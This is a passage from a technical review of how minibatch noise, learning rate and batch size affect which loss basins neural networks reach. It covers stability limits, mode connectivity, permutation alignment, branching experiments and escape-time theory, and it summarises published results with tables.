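| Batch size | Highest stable η | Limit from the trace, 2B/Tr(H) | Limit from the largest eigenvalue, 2/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.146 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
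| 100 | 0.198 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1998 | 18 | 0.2 |

The limit is almost entirely on η/B at a batch size of 1 and almost entirely on η at 100, beyond which larger batches hardly change it. Smith and colleagues' sweep over batch sizes showed the same pattern, as the best learning rate rose in proportion to B and then stopped rising.

The condition suggests another way the noise ratio could determine how flat a minimum is. In the free-energy account, a run visits many basins and spends most of its time in the ones with the best balance of depth and width. In the stability account, a run cannot stay where the curvature is too high. This does not require it to cross between basins or reach equilibrium, so the stability account is easier to reconcile with training runs of ordinary length. However, it sets only an upper limit on the curvature, and a run may end well below that limit.

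Lavie and colleagues studied a simplified model that learns only the weights on top of frozen random features, so its curvature never changes. They also rescaled every update to the same length, which raises the effective learning rate as the gradient shrinks. In models with enough features, minibatch noise stopped this rise below a certain batch size, and the 2/λ limit stopped it above that size. The crossover batch size was finite and depended on the width of the model. Experiments with linearised ResNets, which also have fixed curvature, supported the predicted effects of batch size. These results show how curvature limits the learning rate, but not how the learning rate pushes a network towards lower curvature.

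### Language models

In Zhou and colleagues' language models, the sharpness was highest soon after training began and then fell steeply, whereas in full-batch gradient descent, as with Cohen's networks, it usually rises. They trained with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight, so the 2/η limit applies to the curvature after the same rescaling. When they raised the learning rate to its peak within 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled, and higher peak rates gave bigger spikes. Over most of the range they tried, the best warmup length grew in proportion to the peak learning rate. The longer warmup gave the sharpness time to fall.

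Later in training, the noise ratio η/B was a good predictor. The three schedules that ended at the same η/B had nearly identical loss curves. Raising the batch size also matched cutting the learning rate at each point in training where Zhou and colleagues tried the change. Raising the batch size in stages to 7.8 million tokens took about a quarter of the data needed to train at 7.8 million throughout, and the final loss was almost the same.

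This is evidence that η/B governs the loss, but weaker evidence about basins. Zhou and colleagues judged the width of a basin by moving the final weights along a random direction and recording the loss. The rise in loss along a random direction reflects the average curvature over all directions, so a few very steep ones among 170 million would hardly show. More importantly, each plot covers only the area around a single run. Comparing plots can show that small batches lead to wider surroundings, but not whether two runs with different batch sizes ended in separate basins or at different heights in the same basin. Testing that requires measuring the loss on the line between the two runs' final weights, which they did not do.

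The match at equal η/B is also less general than these curves suggest. For Adam and its variants, several theories predict that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. Under that rule, making the batch 16 times larger would have the same effect as making the learning rate 4 times lower, but Zhou and colleagues found that it had the same effect as making the learning rate 16 times lower. The difference may arise because the square-root rule assumes that noise dominates the gradients, and their smallest batch, at 0.49 million tokens, was already of the same order as the gradient noise scales that Aach and colleagues measured for language models.

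Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tested scaling rules for Muon, a newer optimiser that reshapes each weight matrix's update to have a similar size in every direction. They tuned the settings for one batch size, then used 216 rules to transfer them to larger batches, always training on the same number of tokens. No rule was best throughout. For language models at batches of a million tokens and above, the rule derived from the differential equation, which keeps η/B constant, did worse than leaving all the settings unchanged. For image classification, a version of the square-root rule came close to full retuning.

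Dang and colleagues explain the failure with a simplified model in which each direction has its own curvature and its own noise. The best learning rate for a direction grows roughly with the square root of the batch size B when noise is large relative to curvature, and roughly in proportion to B when curvature is large relative to noise. Since a real network has both kinds of direction, a single learning rate can't suit all of them.

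They checked this in a language model by increasing the batch size 16-fold partway through training and doubling the learning rate twice. The loss was higher than in a run that kept the small batch. Next, they kept small-batch updates in the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions and used large-batch updates everywhere else. This removed 35% to 59.5% of the difference in loss over the next 8% of training. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed the difference by at most 3%.

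## 2018 to 2025: when two training runs commit to the same basin

To find out whether two runs ended in the same basin, researchers first looked for curved low-loss paths between trained networks, and almost always found them. They then measured the loss along the straight line between networks trained from copies of a single network.

### Curved paths between separate runs

In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) connected networks trained from different random weights. Their simplest path runs straight from the first network to a movable point θ, then straight to the second. Starting with θ halfway between the networks, they repeatedly picked a random point on the path, calculated the gradient of the loss there, and moved θ to reduce the loss at that point. Over many repetitions, this lowers the average loss along the path.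 They did the same with a smooth curve that bends toward θ.

The table gives the highest test error on the straight line and on the smooth curve, next to the error of the worse endpoint.

| Network | Data | Worse endpoint | Worst point on the line | Worst point on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158 | CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 80.0% | 6.2% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 66.6% | 4.8% |
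| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 29.9% | 99.0% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-164 | CIFAR-100 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% |

Random guessing gives 90% error on CIFAR-10 and 99% on CIFAR-100, so networks at some points along several of these lines do no better than chance. Along the curves, accuracy drops by at most about two percentage points. The curves are also fairly short, at 1.5 to 2.1 times the length of the straight line for the CIFAR-10 networks.

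The curves pass through networks that make different predictions. For ResNet-164, averaging the predictions of one endpoint and a network 40% of the way along the curve was as accurate as averaging the predictions of both endpoints. The path therefore does more than rescale the layers of one network, which would leave its function unchanged.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found similar paths with a method from chemistry. They placed a chain of points between two networks and moved each point toward lower loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so the points could not slide back to the ends. They added points where the loss between neighbours was too high. They connected ten networks for each architecture. On CIFAR-10, the highest training loss on the paths between DenseNets, a type of deep convolutional network,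 averaged 0.0046, compared with 0.0008 at the ends and 2.3 for an untrained network. The highest test error on the path was 6.0%, compared with 5.6% at the ends.

The barriers were larger for small networks and for CIFAR-100. In a network with a single convolutional layer of 12 channels, the barrier raised the loss from 0.54 to 0.64. Draxler and colleagues conclude that the minima of modern networks are better seen as parts of one connected region than as the bottoms of separate valleys.

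Neither group varied the training recipe. Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, did. They trained a reference VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with SGD, a batch size of 100 and an initial learning rate of 0.05. They then trained six variants, each with one change:

- a batch size of 4,000
- Adam instead of SGD
- a learning rate that falls linearly instead of in steps
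- a weight decay 100 times smaller
- starting weights with a larger spread
- no data augmentation

A few epochs of training produced a one-bend path from the reference to each of the six variants, and every network along these paths was almost as accurate as the endpoints. Since all six paths start at the reference, any two variants can be connected by joining their paths there.

The network trained with a batch size of 4,000 matters most for the noise question. Gotmare and colleagues kept the learning rate the same, so its noise ratio was one-fortieth of the reference network's. If the two networks are a sharp and a flat minimum, as Keskar and colleagues' results suggest, a low-loss path still joins them. Because the test gives the same result at such different noise ratios, it can't show whether the noise level decides which basin a run reaches.

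The search for the point θ can adjust as many coordinates as the network has weights to keep the loss low. The straight line is stricter because its two endpoints determine it completely, so a high loss in the middle is evidence about them.

### Branching one network into two

Frankle and colleagues used the line to ask when the outcome of a training run stops depending on its random draws. Their procedure, now the standard branching experiment, works as follows:

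1. Train a network from random weights for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end with different data orders and different random augmentation.
4. Measure the barrier in the error rate between the two final networks, using 30 evenly spaced points on the line.
5. Repeat for three sets of starting weights and three data orders each, and average the nine results.

If the average barrier is below 2 percentage points, the network is stable at step k. This cutoff allows for chance variation and is about as large as the rises in error along the 2018 curved paths. With k = 0, the copies share only their starting weights. Repeating the procedure with larger k shows when a run commits to a basin.

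| Network | Data | Weights | Initial learning rate | Batch size | Stable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 266,000 | 0.0012 (Adam) | 60 | the start |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 274,000 | 0.1 | 128 | step 2,000 of 63,000 (3%) |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 14.7 million | 0.1 | 128 | step 1,000 of 63,000 (1.5%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 25.5 million | 0.4 | 1,024 | epoch 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 27.1 million | 0.03 | 1,024 | epoch 28 of 171 (16%) |

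Only LeNet, a small fully connected network, was stable from the start, with error rising by less than one point along the line between two trained copies. For the other four networks, when the copies shared only their starting weights, error along that line rose to the level of random guessing. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because ResNet-20 has almost the same number of weights as LeNet.

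The ImageNet figures depend on measuring test error. On the training images the barriers were slightly higher, so ResNet-50 became stable later than epoch 18, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any branching point Frankle and colleagues tried.

Later branches might stay connected simply because they have fewer training steps left in which to drift apart. Frankle and colleagues tested this by restarting the learning-rate schedule at the branching point and training every copy for the full number of steps from there. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the barriers were indistinguishable from those measured without this control. The team did not repeat the control on ImageNet.

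The learning rate for ResNet-20 was 0.1 from the first step until step 32,000, so η/B was the same at step 0, when the network was unstable, as at step 2,000, when it was stable. The network had changed between those steps, so any effect of η/B on the final basin depends on when in training it acts.

Frankle and colleagues developed the branching test to study pruning, in which one trains a network, removes the smallest weights, returns the rest to their earlier values and trains again. Pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable in the test. At a learning rate of 0.1, a ResNet-20 with 16.8% of its weights, reset to their starting values, reached 88.5% accuracy, against 91.7% for the full network. At 0.01, a network with 8.6% of its weights reached 89.0%, against 88.8% for the full one. With a long warmup, the pruned network also matched the full one. This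 was early evidence that gentler training makes the outcome more predictable, though both changes made the full network less accurate.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes a version of the procedure for language models. After the branch, both copies read the same text in different orders. The new copy also inherits the optimiser's running averages, so that branching does not disturb training in any other way. The comparison is a separate network with its own starting weights and the same learning rates and batch sizes.

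### The same basin with the neurons relabelled

Neuron order alone can create a barrier between two networks that compute the same function. Suppose a network has one input x, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output. The incoming weights are 1 and −1, and both outgoing weights are 1, so the output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. Swapping the two neurons changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the output unchanged. The midpoint between the two versions has incoming weights of 0 and 0, so its output is zero for every input. If the task is to compute |x|, both versions are exactly right, but the midpoint is wrong for every input except x = 0.

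This relabelling is a permutation of the neurons. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculate about 10^3498 possible permutations for a network with three layers of 512 neurons and 10^55109 for ResNet-50. Every solution therefore has that many exact copies in weight space, so two runs that learned the same function would almost never order their neurons the same way.

Curved paths can get around this if the network has spare capacity. Draxler and colleagues consider a network that needs both of its hidden neurons, A and B. Swapping them continuously always causes an error somewhere along the way. A third neuron makes an error-free swap possible. It takes over B's role, B learns A's role, and A then takes over B's old role from the third neuron. At each stage, the output does not depend on the neuron that is changing. Averaging the two endpoints skips these stages.

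Without spare capacity, even a curved low-loss path between two minima may not exist. In the earlier two-weight example, the loss ½(ab − 1)² is zero when ab = 1, with a and b both positive or both negative. Any path from a positive a to a negative one passes through a = 0, where the loss is ½. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) covers linear networks whose weight matrices are invertible. Similarly, no low-loss path in these networks connects minima where the determinant of a weight matrix has opposite signs. Swapping two neurons flips the sign, so reordering neurons can make it possible to connect minima that no low-loss path connected before.

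Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most SGD solutions would fall in one basin if their hidden units were suitably reordered, so apparent differences in basin would usually come from the order of the units. They took one trained network, permuted it at random many times and measured the barriers between the versions. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) report in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that these barriers had a similar distribution to those between independently trained networks. That fits the conjecture but doesn't establish it, since two unrelated solutions could produce barriers of the same height.

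Direct evidence requires finding a permutation that removes the barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues tried three ways of pairing the neurons of two networks:

- **Matching activations.** Run the same data through both networks and pair neurons that respond alike.
- **Matching weights.** Pair neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are alike, without using any data.
- **Learning the permutation.** Adjust the pairing by gradient descent to lower the loss at the midpoint.

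Weight matching scores each possible pairing of the two networks' neurons by summing the products of corresponding weights. In the |x| example, keeping the original order gives −1 − 1 for the incoming weights and 1 + 1 for the outgoing ones, a total of 0. Swapping the neurons gives a total of 4, so the method swaps them and recovers an identical network. In a deeper network, reordering one layer changes the scores for the next, and finding the best overall pairing is computationally intractable. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore optimise one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeat until nothing improves. This takes seconds to minutes. Learning the permutation instead gave slightly lower barriers but took far more computation.

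All three methods removed the barrier between fully connected networks on MNIST. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the largest reduction was 67%. Reordering did not connect fully connected networks early in training, and the barrier that remained after reordering shrank gradually as training continued.

Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a small example in which no permutation connects two good solutions, though SGD would not find those solutions. So when permutation does connect two solutions, it works partly because the training procedure tends to find solutions that can be connected this way.

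### Narrow networks and other limits

Most networks that reordering connects completely are very wide. On CIFAR-10, *Do We Really Need Permutations?* notes that matching weights needed a VGG-16 four times the usual width and a ResNet-20 32 times the usual width. ResNet-20s of the usual width kept a clear barrier. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) notes that a different search method also left a low but non-zero barrier between two-layer networks on CIFAR-10.

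Theoretical work shows that wider networks do not always connect better. Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, studied two-layer ReLU networks that learn to imitate another network. As the width grows, the loss barrier between two trained networks, after their neurons are reordered to match, falls, rises and then falls again.

If a barrier remains after reordering, either the networks are in different basins or the search missed the right permutation. There are too many permutations to check them all, and Ainsworth and colleagues accept that the conjecture is practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width. Entezari and colleagues also limited the formal version to sufficiently wide networks, so the failures at ordinary width don't contradict it.

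*Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports a notable loss barrier between convolutional networks even after reordering their neurons. It adds that at large learning rates, SGD seems to reach solutions that differ in more than neuron order. If so, noise, or at least step length, would be one reason networks end up in different basins. But the learning rate changes both, so this result can't separate their effects, and failing to find a reordering that removes the barrier is only weak evidence that the basins really differ.

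Part of the remaining barrier comes from the averaging itself. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues found in *REPAIR* (2022) that the signals inside an averaged network vary too little from one input to the next. If two paired neurons each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, their average has a variance of only 0.75. The signal shrinks again in each layer, so the effect is largest in deep networks. Rescaling the signals to their normal spread reduced the barrier after reordering by 74% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and by 90% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The rescaled network no longer lies exactly on the line, so this result is weaker than strict linear connectivity.

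At extreme widths, reordering may be unnecessary. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* compares the accuracy lost at the midpoint of two independently trained networks with and without matching their weights:

| Network | Width | Data | Accuracy lost without reordering | Accuracy lost with reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 16× | MNIST | 0.5 points | none |
| VGG-11 | 16× | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 points | 7.0 points |
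| ResNet-20 | 32× | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 points | 5.1 points |

The results vary a lot between runs, so the differences in the last two rows are uncertain. But even without reordering, the midpoint is nearly as accurate as the endpoints, whereas the midpoint of two ordinary networks has close to chance accuracy. The midpoint stays accurate because the two solutions barely interfere with each other in very wide networks. Each layer of the averaged network then outputs roughly the sum of the two networks' outputs, scaled down by a factor that shrinks with depth. The averaged network makes the same predictions as an ensemble of the two, but with too little confidence, so the loss barrier is near zero only after the confidence is rescaled. The barrier also returns when weight decay is too weak, so it depends on training as well as width.

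Sharma and colleagues raise a further problem with the claim of a single basin. The evidence shows that some permutation connects any two networks, but a single basin requires one fixed reordering of each network that connects all of them to each other. If one permutation connects network B to network A and another connects C to A, the reordered B and C may not be connected. They found little evidence for the stronger claim in earlier work. In their own experiments with three networks, barriers fell as width increased, which suggests that the claim may hold for very wide networks.

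They also found that one permutation could align two runs at every stage of training. The same permutation aligned a whole linearly connected basin with a network from another basin. Branches that stay linearly connected can therefore share one permutation, while branches that separate may each need their own.

### Identical batches, different basins

The two copies in a branching experiment start with their neurons in the same order, but the order could still diverge during training. Kwok and colleagues tested whether this divergence, or something in training other than the different noise, could cause a barrier between the copies.

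They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, with η = 0.1, B = 128 and a warmup over the first 2% of training. At a chosen step they copied the network, made a tiny change to the weights of one copy, and trained both on the same batches in the same order with the same augmentation. They forced the hardware to compute deterministically and confirmed that two unchanged copies ended up identical, so any difference at the end came from the change to the weights.

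The change was either a single extra gradient step on a random batch, which moves the weights in a direction that training might have taken anyway, or Gaussian noise spread across all directions. The size of each change was measured relative to the network's random starting weights.

At the start of training, a change of 0.01% was enough to produce a large barrier. A change of that scale to a single weight was also enough, though it is smaller than the rounding differences that ordinary hardware introduces. Summers and Dinneen had found that a single-bit change can make trained networks disagree on test images, and this result shows that a tiny change can also put them in different basins. Kwok and colleagues call this the butterfly effect.

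The sensitivity faded quickly. The same small changes produced much lower barriers when Kwok and colleagues made them 0.5% of the way through training, about 125 steps in and well within the warmup. Halfway through training, only a change as large as 10% of the starting weights produced a barrier. At the start, the direction of the change hardly mattered, which suggests the state of the network causes the early sensitivity. Later, changes along a gradient step produced higher barriers than Gaussian changes did.

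Reordering neurons to match weights usually lowers the barrier between independently trained networks at least somewhat, but it didn't lower the barrier between these copies at all. The copies' internal signals also differed more when the barrier was higher. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies learned different functions, though they can't rule out that a better search would find a suitable reordering.

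So two runs can separate without any difference in their noise. Different data orders are one way to push two copies slightly apart, but early in training almost any small push is enough. The learning rate could affect the final basin in two ways. In an ordinary branching experiment, η/B sets how hard the random draws push the copies apart, and η also affects how much training amplifies a push. Each gradient step multiplies a displacement along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. Where the loss curves downward, for example with λ = −5, a learning rate of 0.1 makes the displacement 1.5 times larger per step. After 20 such steps, a displacement of 0.0001 would grow to about 0.33.

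That calculation assumes fixed curvature, but the curvature changes during training. Kwok and colleagues measured the distance between the copies throughout training and found that neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially. They did not determine what drives the separation.

Both copies trained on the same batches of 128, which still add noise, so the experiment doesn't show that two full-batch runs would also separate. A single change is also a milder disturbance than different batches for the rest of training. Kwok and colleagues confirmed that the usual branching experiment, which uses different batches, produced barriers at least as high as those from a single change.

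### Warmup, width and pretraining

Kwok and colleagues repeated the experiment with other training settings. The copies were less likely to separate when the warmup was ten times as long, or when a ResNet-8 with twice as many channels per layer replaced the ResNet-20. The ResNet-8 was the most stable setting they tried, but it was both wider and shallower, so the experiment doesn't show whether width or depth made the difference. Combining it with the longer warmup helped further, but changes at the very start of training still caused barriers. Training was less stable with Adam than with SGD.

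Their result on batch size is unclear. They tried B = 512 at the same learning rate, which lowers the noise ratio by a factor of four. In the main text they write that the larger batch improved stability, but in an appendix they write that it led to higher barriers. The two passages are also inconsistent about weight decay. The large-batch runs also had 10,000 steps instead of 25,000, so this comparison provides little evidence about noise either way. Later experiments varied the learning rate and batch size more systematically.

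Networks already trained on another task are much harder to separate. Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, continued training it on CIFAR-10, and changed one copy at the start of the second stage. When training continued from a late checkpoint, changes of up to 1% of the starting scale left a barrier of 0.00. A checkpoint from the first 0.24% of pretraining behaved more like a new network. The copies were also somewhat more stable when moving from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 than in the other direction.

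These copies remained linearly connected but were still far apart in weight space. Training amplified even the smallest change, 0.001%, to a final distance of 39.4, and a change a hundred times larger led to a distance of 39.5. Distance is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the barrier. Kwok and colleagues found that distance and barrier were strongly related in small image classifiers trained from scratch, but had little or no relation in fine-tuned language models.

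More pretraining does not always lower the barriers between fine-tuned models. Kwok and colleagues took checkpoints of the language model BERT after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps and fine-tuned each on five text-classification tasks. On two of the tasks, the most heavily pretrained checkpoint produced the highest barriers. A vision transformer given extra training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as the same model without it. Longer pretraining could also make OLMo, a language model with about a billion weights, less stable during fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Kwok and colleagues suspect that heavily pretrained models overfit the original data and become brittle when they have to learn something new, but they did not test this.

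## 2018 to 2026: whether noise can move a network out of its basin

The free-energy formula of 2017 gives the probability of finding a run in each basin (here again, the region around one minimum), but only once the run has visited all of them many times. A run moves from one basin to another when noise pushes the weights over the ridge between them, and much of the later theory calculates how long that takes.

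### How long an escape takes

Near a minimum, noise pushes the weights up the slope and the gradient pulls them back. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, the chance of finding the weights at a height ΔL above the bottom falls as exp(−ΔL/τ), where τ is the temperature. The average time to cross a ridge of height ΔL therefore grows as exp(ΔL/τ), which is known as the Arrhenius law.

For a barrier of 0.1, the exponential factor is about 150 at τ = 0.02 and about 5 × 10⁸ at τ = 0.005. If the curvature along the escape direction is equally strong at the minimum and at the top of the barrier, the escape time is this factor times 2π, divided by that curvature. With a curvature of 1 and η = 0.1, escape takes about 9,300 steps at τ = 0.02 and about 30 billion at τ = 0.005. Training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at a batch size of 128 takes about 78,000 steps.

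In the earlier example of a deep and a flat basin, those two temperatures corresponded to batch sizes of 128 and 512. If a ridge 0.1 high separated the basins, the small-batch run could cross it several times and might come close to the predicted odds. The run at 512 would stay in whichever basin it entered first, so the 50–50 odds would not predict where it ended up.

The exponential growth also holds for SGD's discrete steps. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, proved that when the learning rate η is small, the average time to reach the lowest minimum grows as exp(E/η), where E depends on the landscape and the noise. They checked this on a function of two variables with three minima, starting 500 runs near the middle one for each learning rate. The logarithm of the average time rose almost linearly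 with 1/η, at about the predicted slope. The average was determined by runs that first strayed into a trap on the far side and had to climb out. If the landscape's only minima are the lowest ones, E is zero and the time no longer grows exponentially.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) accordingly calls noise "a costly and indirect mechanism" for leaving a bad basin.

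The height of the barrier may also be a poor guide to the escape time. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports escape times in linear networks that follow the exponential law, but with an effective barrier about 50 times the barrier in the loss. The paper attributes the gap to a minimum that is narrow in most directions and an exit that is wide, which is doubtful. In the standard formula, a narrow minimum with a wide exit makes escape faster. Curvature also multiplies the escape time by the same factor at every temperature, so it can't change how steeply the time rises as the noise weakens.

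### Noise that follows the curvature

SGD's noise is not equally strong in every direction. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, compared the covariance of the minibatch noise with the Hessian in a small trained network on MNIST. The covariance was close to the Hessian divided by B, with a correlation of up to 0.999 between matching entries. A direction with curvature λ then has its own temperature, ηλ/(2B), and the exponential factor in the escape time becomes

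exp(2B · ΔL/(ηλ))

This simple case assumes that the curvature along the escape route is equally strong at the minimum and at the top of the ridge. The full formula uses a weighted mix of the two curvatures. The table gives the average number of steps to cross a barrier of only 0.01 at η = 0.1.

| Curvature λ | B = 64 | B = 128 | B = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 390 | 9,500 | 5.7 million |
| 2 | 19,000 | 11 million | 4 × 10¹² |
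| 1 | 23 million | 8 × 10¹² | 10²⁴ |

Halving the curvature at the minimum changes the exponent in the escape time as much as doubling the batch size does. If the noise were equal in every direction, halving the curvature would lengthen the escape by a factor of only about 1.4. Because of this difference, Xie and colleagues say that SGD favours flat minima exponentially more than sharp ones.

They tested the formula by simulating 100 escapes for each setting, first on a standard test function in ten dimensions and then with very small networks, such as one with two layers of width 10, on four small datasets. They rescaled the weights to vary the sharpness without changing the barrier. The logarithm of the escape time grew in proportion to B, to 1/η and to the inverse of the sharpness, as predicted. The escapes took between 50 and 100,000 steps, so the formula works when a run escapes in a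 reasonable time. The experiments don't show how high the barriers are in a large network.

Xie and colleagues conclude that large-batch training ends in sharp minima because it doesn't have time to leave them. Hoffer and colleagues' repaired large-batch runs are hard to reconcile with this. Their noise ratio was 5.7 times lower than in the small-batch runs, which makes the exponent in the escape time 5.7 times larger. A barrier that slowed the small-batch run by a factor of 150 would therefore slow the large-batch run by a factor of about 10¹². Yet the large-batch runs matched the small-batch runs' accuracy in the same number of updates, so small batches probably didn't owe their accuracy to crossing barriers of that kind.

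Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used Tr(HΣ) to measure how well noise aligns with the steep directions of the loss, where H is the Hessian and Σ is the covariance of the noise. Shortly after a run starts at a minimum, its average loss has risen in proportion to this quantity, which is the sum, over the Hessian's eigenvectors, of the curvature times the noise variance in each direction. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100, 999 others have a curvature of 0.1, and the noise variances add up to 1. Tr(HΣ) is about 0.2 if the noise is spread evenly and about 50 if it is distributed in proportion to the curvature, so the loss rises about 250 times as fast in the second case.

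Zhu and colleagues trained a network with 11,330 weights on 1,200 clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, 200 of them with random labels. After 3,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent, the network reached a sharp minimum. They then continued training from there with different kinds of noise of equal total size. Both SGD and gradient descent with artificial noise along the steepest directions moved to flatter solutions with better test accuracy. The network stayed where it was when the noise was spread evenly over all directions. SGD also moved to flatter solutions when it started from the endpoints of full-batch gradient descent with VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of house numbers.

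These runs show that noise can move a network away from a sharp solution, and that the direction of the noise matters. They are weaker evidence that SGD crossed a ridge in the loss, because Zhu and colleagues tracked accuracy and sharpness but not the loss between the old and new solutions. The stability condition for minibatches implies that a minimum can be stable for full-batch gradient descent but unstable for small batches at the same learning rate. SGD would then leave that minimum without having to cross a ridge.

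All these formulas assume roughly Gaussian noise. If the noise had heavy tails, SGD would occasionally make very large jumps that could clear a barrier in one step, and the barrier's height would matter much less. Some researchers have reported such noise. Xie and colleagues found heavy tails when they pooled the gradients of all the weights, but the noise looked close to Gaussian when they compared one minibatch with another. This held for batch sizes above 16, so very small batches may behave differently.

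### Noise that fades as the network fits its data

The noise also weakens as the loss falls, which makes late escapes much harder. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, calculated the effect for a squared-error loss, where the noise covariance near a minimum is about 2L/B times the Hessian. A direction with curvature λ then has a temperature of about ηλL/B, which rises as the run climbs and L grows. A small climb dL adds dL divided by the temperature to the exponent, or (B/(ηλ)) · dL/L. Adding this up from the minimum to the top of the ridge gives (B/(ηλ)) · log(L_top/L_min). The exponential of a logarithm is a power, so the escape time grows as

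(L_top/L_min) raised to the power B/(ηλ) + 1 − n/2

where n is the number of directions with substantial curvature. What counts is the ratio of the two losses, not the difference between them.

With B = 16, η = 0.1, λ = 4 and n = 10, the power is 36. A barrier of 0.01 then has very different effects at different stages of training:

| Loss at the minimum | Loss at the top | Ratio | Factor in the escape time |
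|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 31 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 11 | 3 × 10³⁷ |

Under the formula, a minimum also becomes unstable once it has too many steep directions, in this case 82 or more. But the formula assumes that the noise is weak and that the steep directions stay the same throughout the basin. The 2026 review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* likewise says that the Arrhenius law breaks down for SGD with a squared-error loss because the noise varies with position.

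Zhu and colleagues measured Tr(HΣ) in a Fashion-MNIST run and found it was about ten million times smaller late in SGD training than at the start. They describe the final minima as almost impossible to leave.

Something similar happens one feature at a time in deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices and have no activation functions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that learn to copy a fixed matrix, picking up its components in order of size. The noise along each component peaked before the network had finished learning it, then decayed to zero. With clean labels, SGD's final distribution was the same as that of noiseless training. With noisy labels, the noise persisted and the weights settled into roughly the distribution that physics predicts at a fixed temperature.

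So in these networks, noise changed how long each component took to learn, but not the order in which they were learned or, with clean labels, where training ended. Corlouer and colleagues also cite 2024 work in which convolutional networks and transformers that switched from high to low noise partway through training reached the same solution as those trained with low noise throughout. Every batch in that work contained new data, so the result may not carry over to training that makes many passes through a fixed dataset.

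### Which basins SGD prefers in the long run

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, worked out where a run would spend its time if it did last long enough, without assuming that the noise is the same everywhere. They assign each move from one minimum to another a number B, which is large if the noise would have to push against the gradient for a long time. The probability of making the move falls as exp(−B/η), where η is the learning rate.

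Suppose there are two minima, A and B, and the difficulty of moving from A to B is 3 and from B to A is 1. The energy of a minimum is the difficulty of reaching it, so A has energy 1 and B has energy 3. The odds of finding the run at A rather than B are exp((3 − 1)/η) to 1, or about 55 to 1 at η = 0.5. With more minima, the energy is the smallest total difficulty of a set of routes that leads to the minimum from all the others. A minimum is likely if it is easy to reach and hard to leave, even if it doesn't have the lowest loss.

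For Gaussian noise of constant strength, the energies depend only on the loss and reproduce the exponential part of the free-energy formula. In Mori and colleagues' theory, the noise instead grows with the loss and aligns with the Hessian. The energy needed to leave a minimum is then inversely proportional to its curvature but grows only with the logarithm of the loss around it. Flatness therefore matters more than depth, and a run can be most likely to be found in a shallow, flat minimum.

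This puts the preference for flat minima on firmer ground than the 2017 derivation did. But the same quantities also determine how long a run takes to leave a basin. In the example, leaving A takes on the order of exp(3/η) steps, which is about 400 at η = 0.5 and 10¹³ at η = 0.1. Lowering the learning rate therefore makes the long-run odds more lopsided, but a run also takes longer to reach them. The theorem also requires that the noise never vanishes, and it does vanish when a network fits every training example exactly.

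### Early hopping, then freezing

If escapes become so slow late in training, any choice between basins has to happen early. Yang and colleagues looked for this in their MNIST runs by saving the weights at many points along an SGD run with B = 50 and η = 0.05, then continuing from each point with full-batch gradient descent. Without noise, each continuation descended into the valley the run occupied at that point.

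Yang and colleagues compared two endpoints by dividing the number of test images that both networks got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. Continuations from early points ended in different solutions, and those from later points ended in flatter ones with lower test loss. They call the step after which all the continuations made nearly the same mistakes the freezing time. In most settings, it came no later than the step at which the network reached perfect training accuracy. Across their whole grid of learning rates η and batch sizes B, the freezing time, measured as steps times η, rose with η/B.

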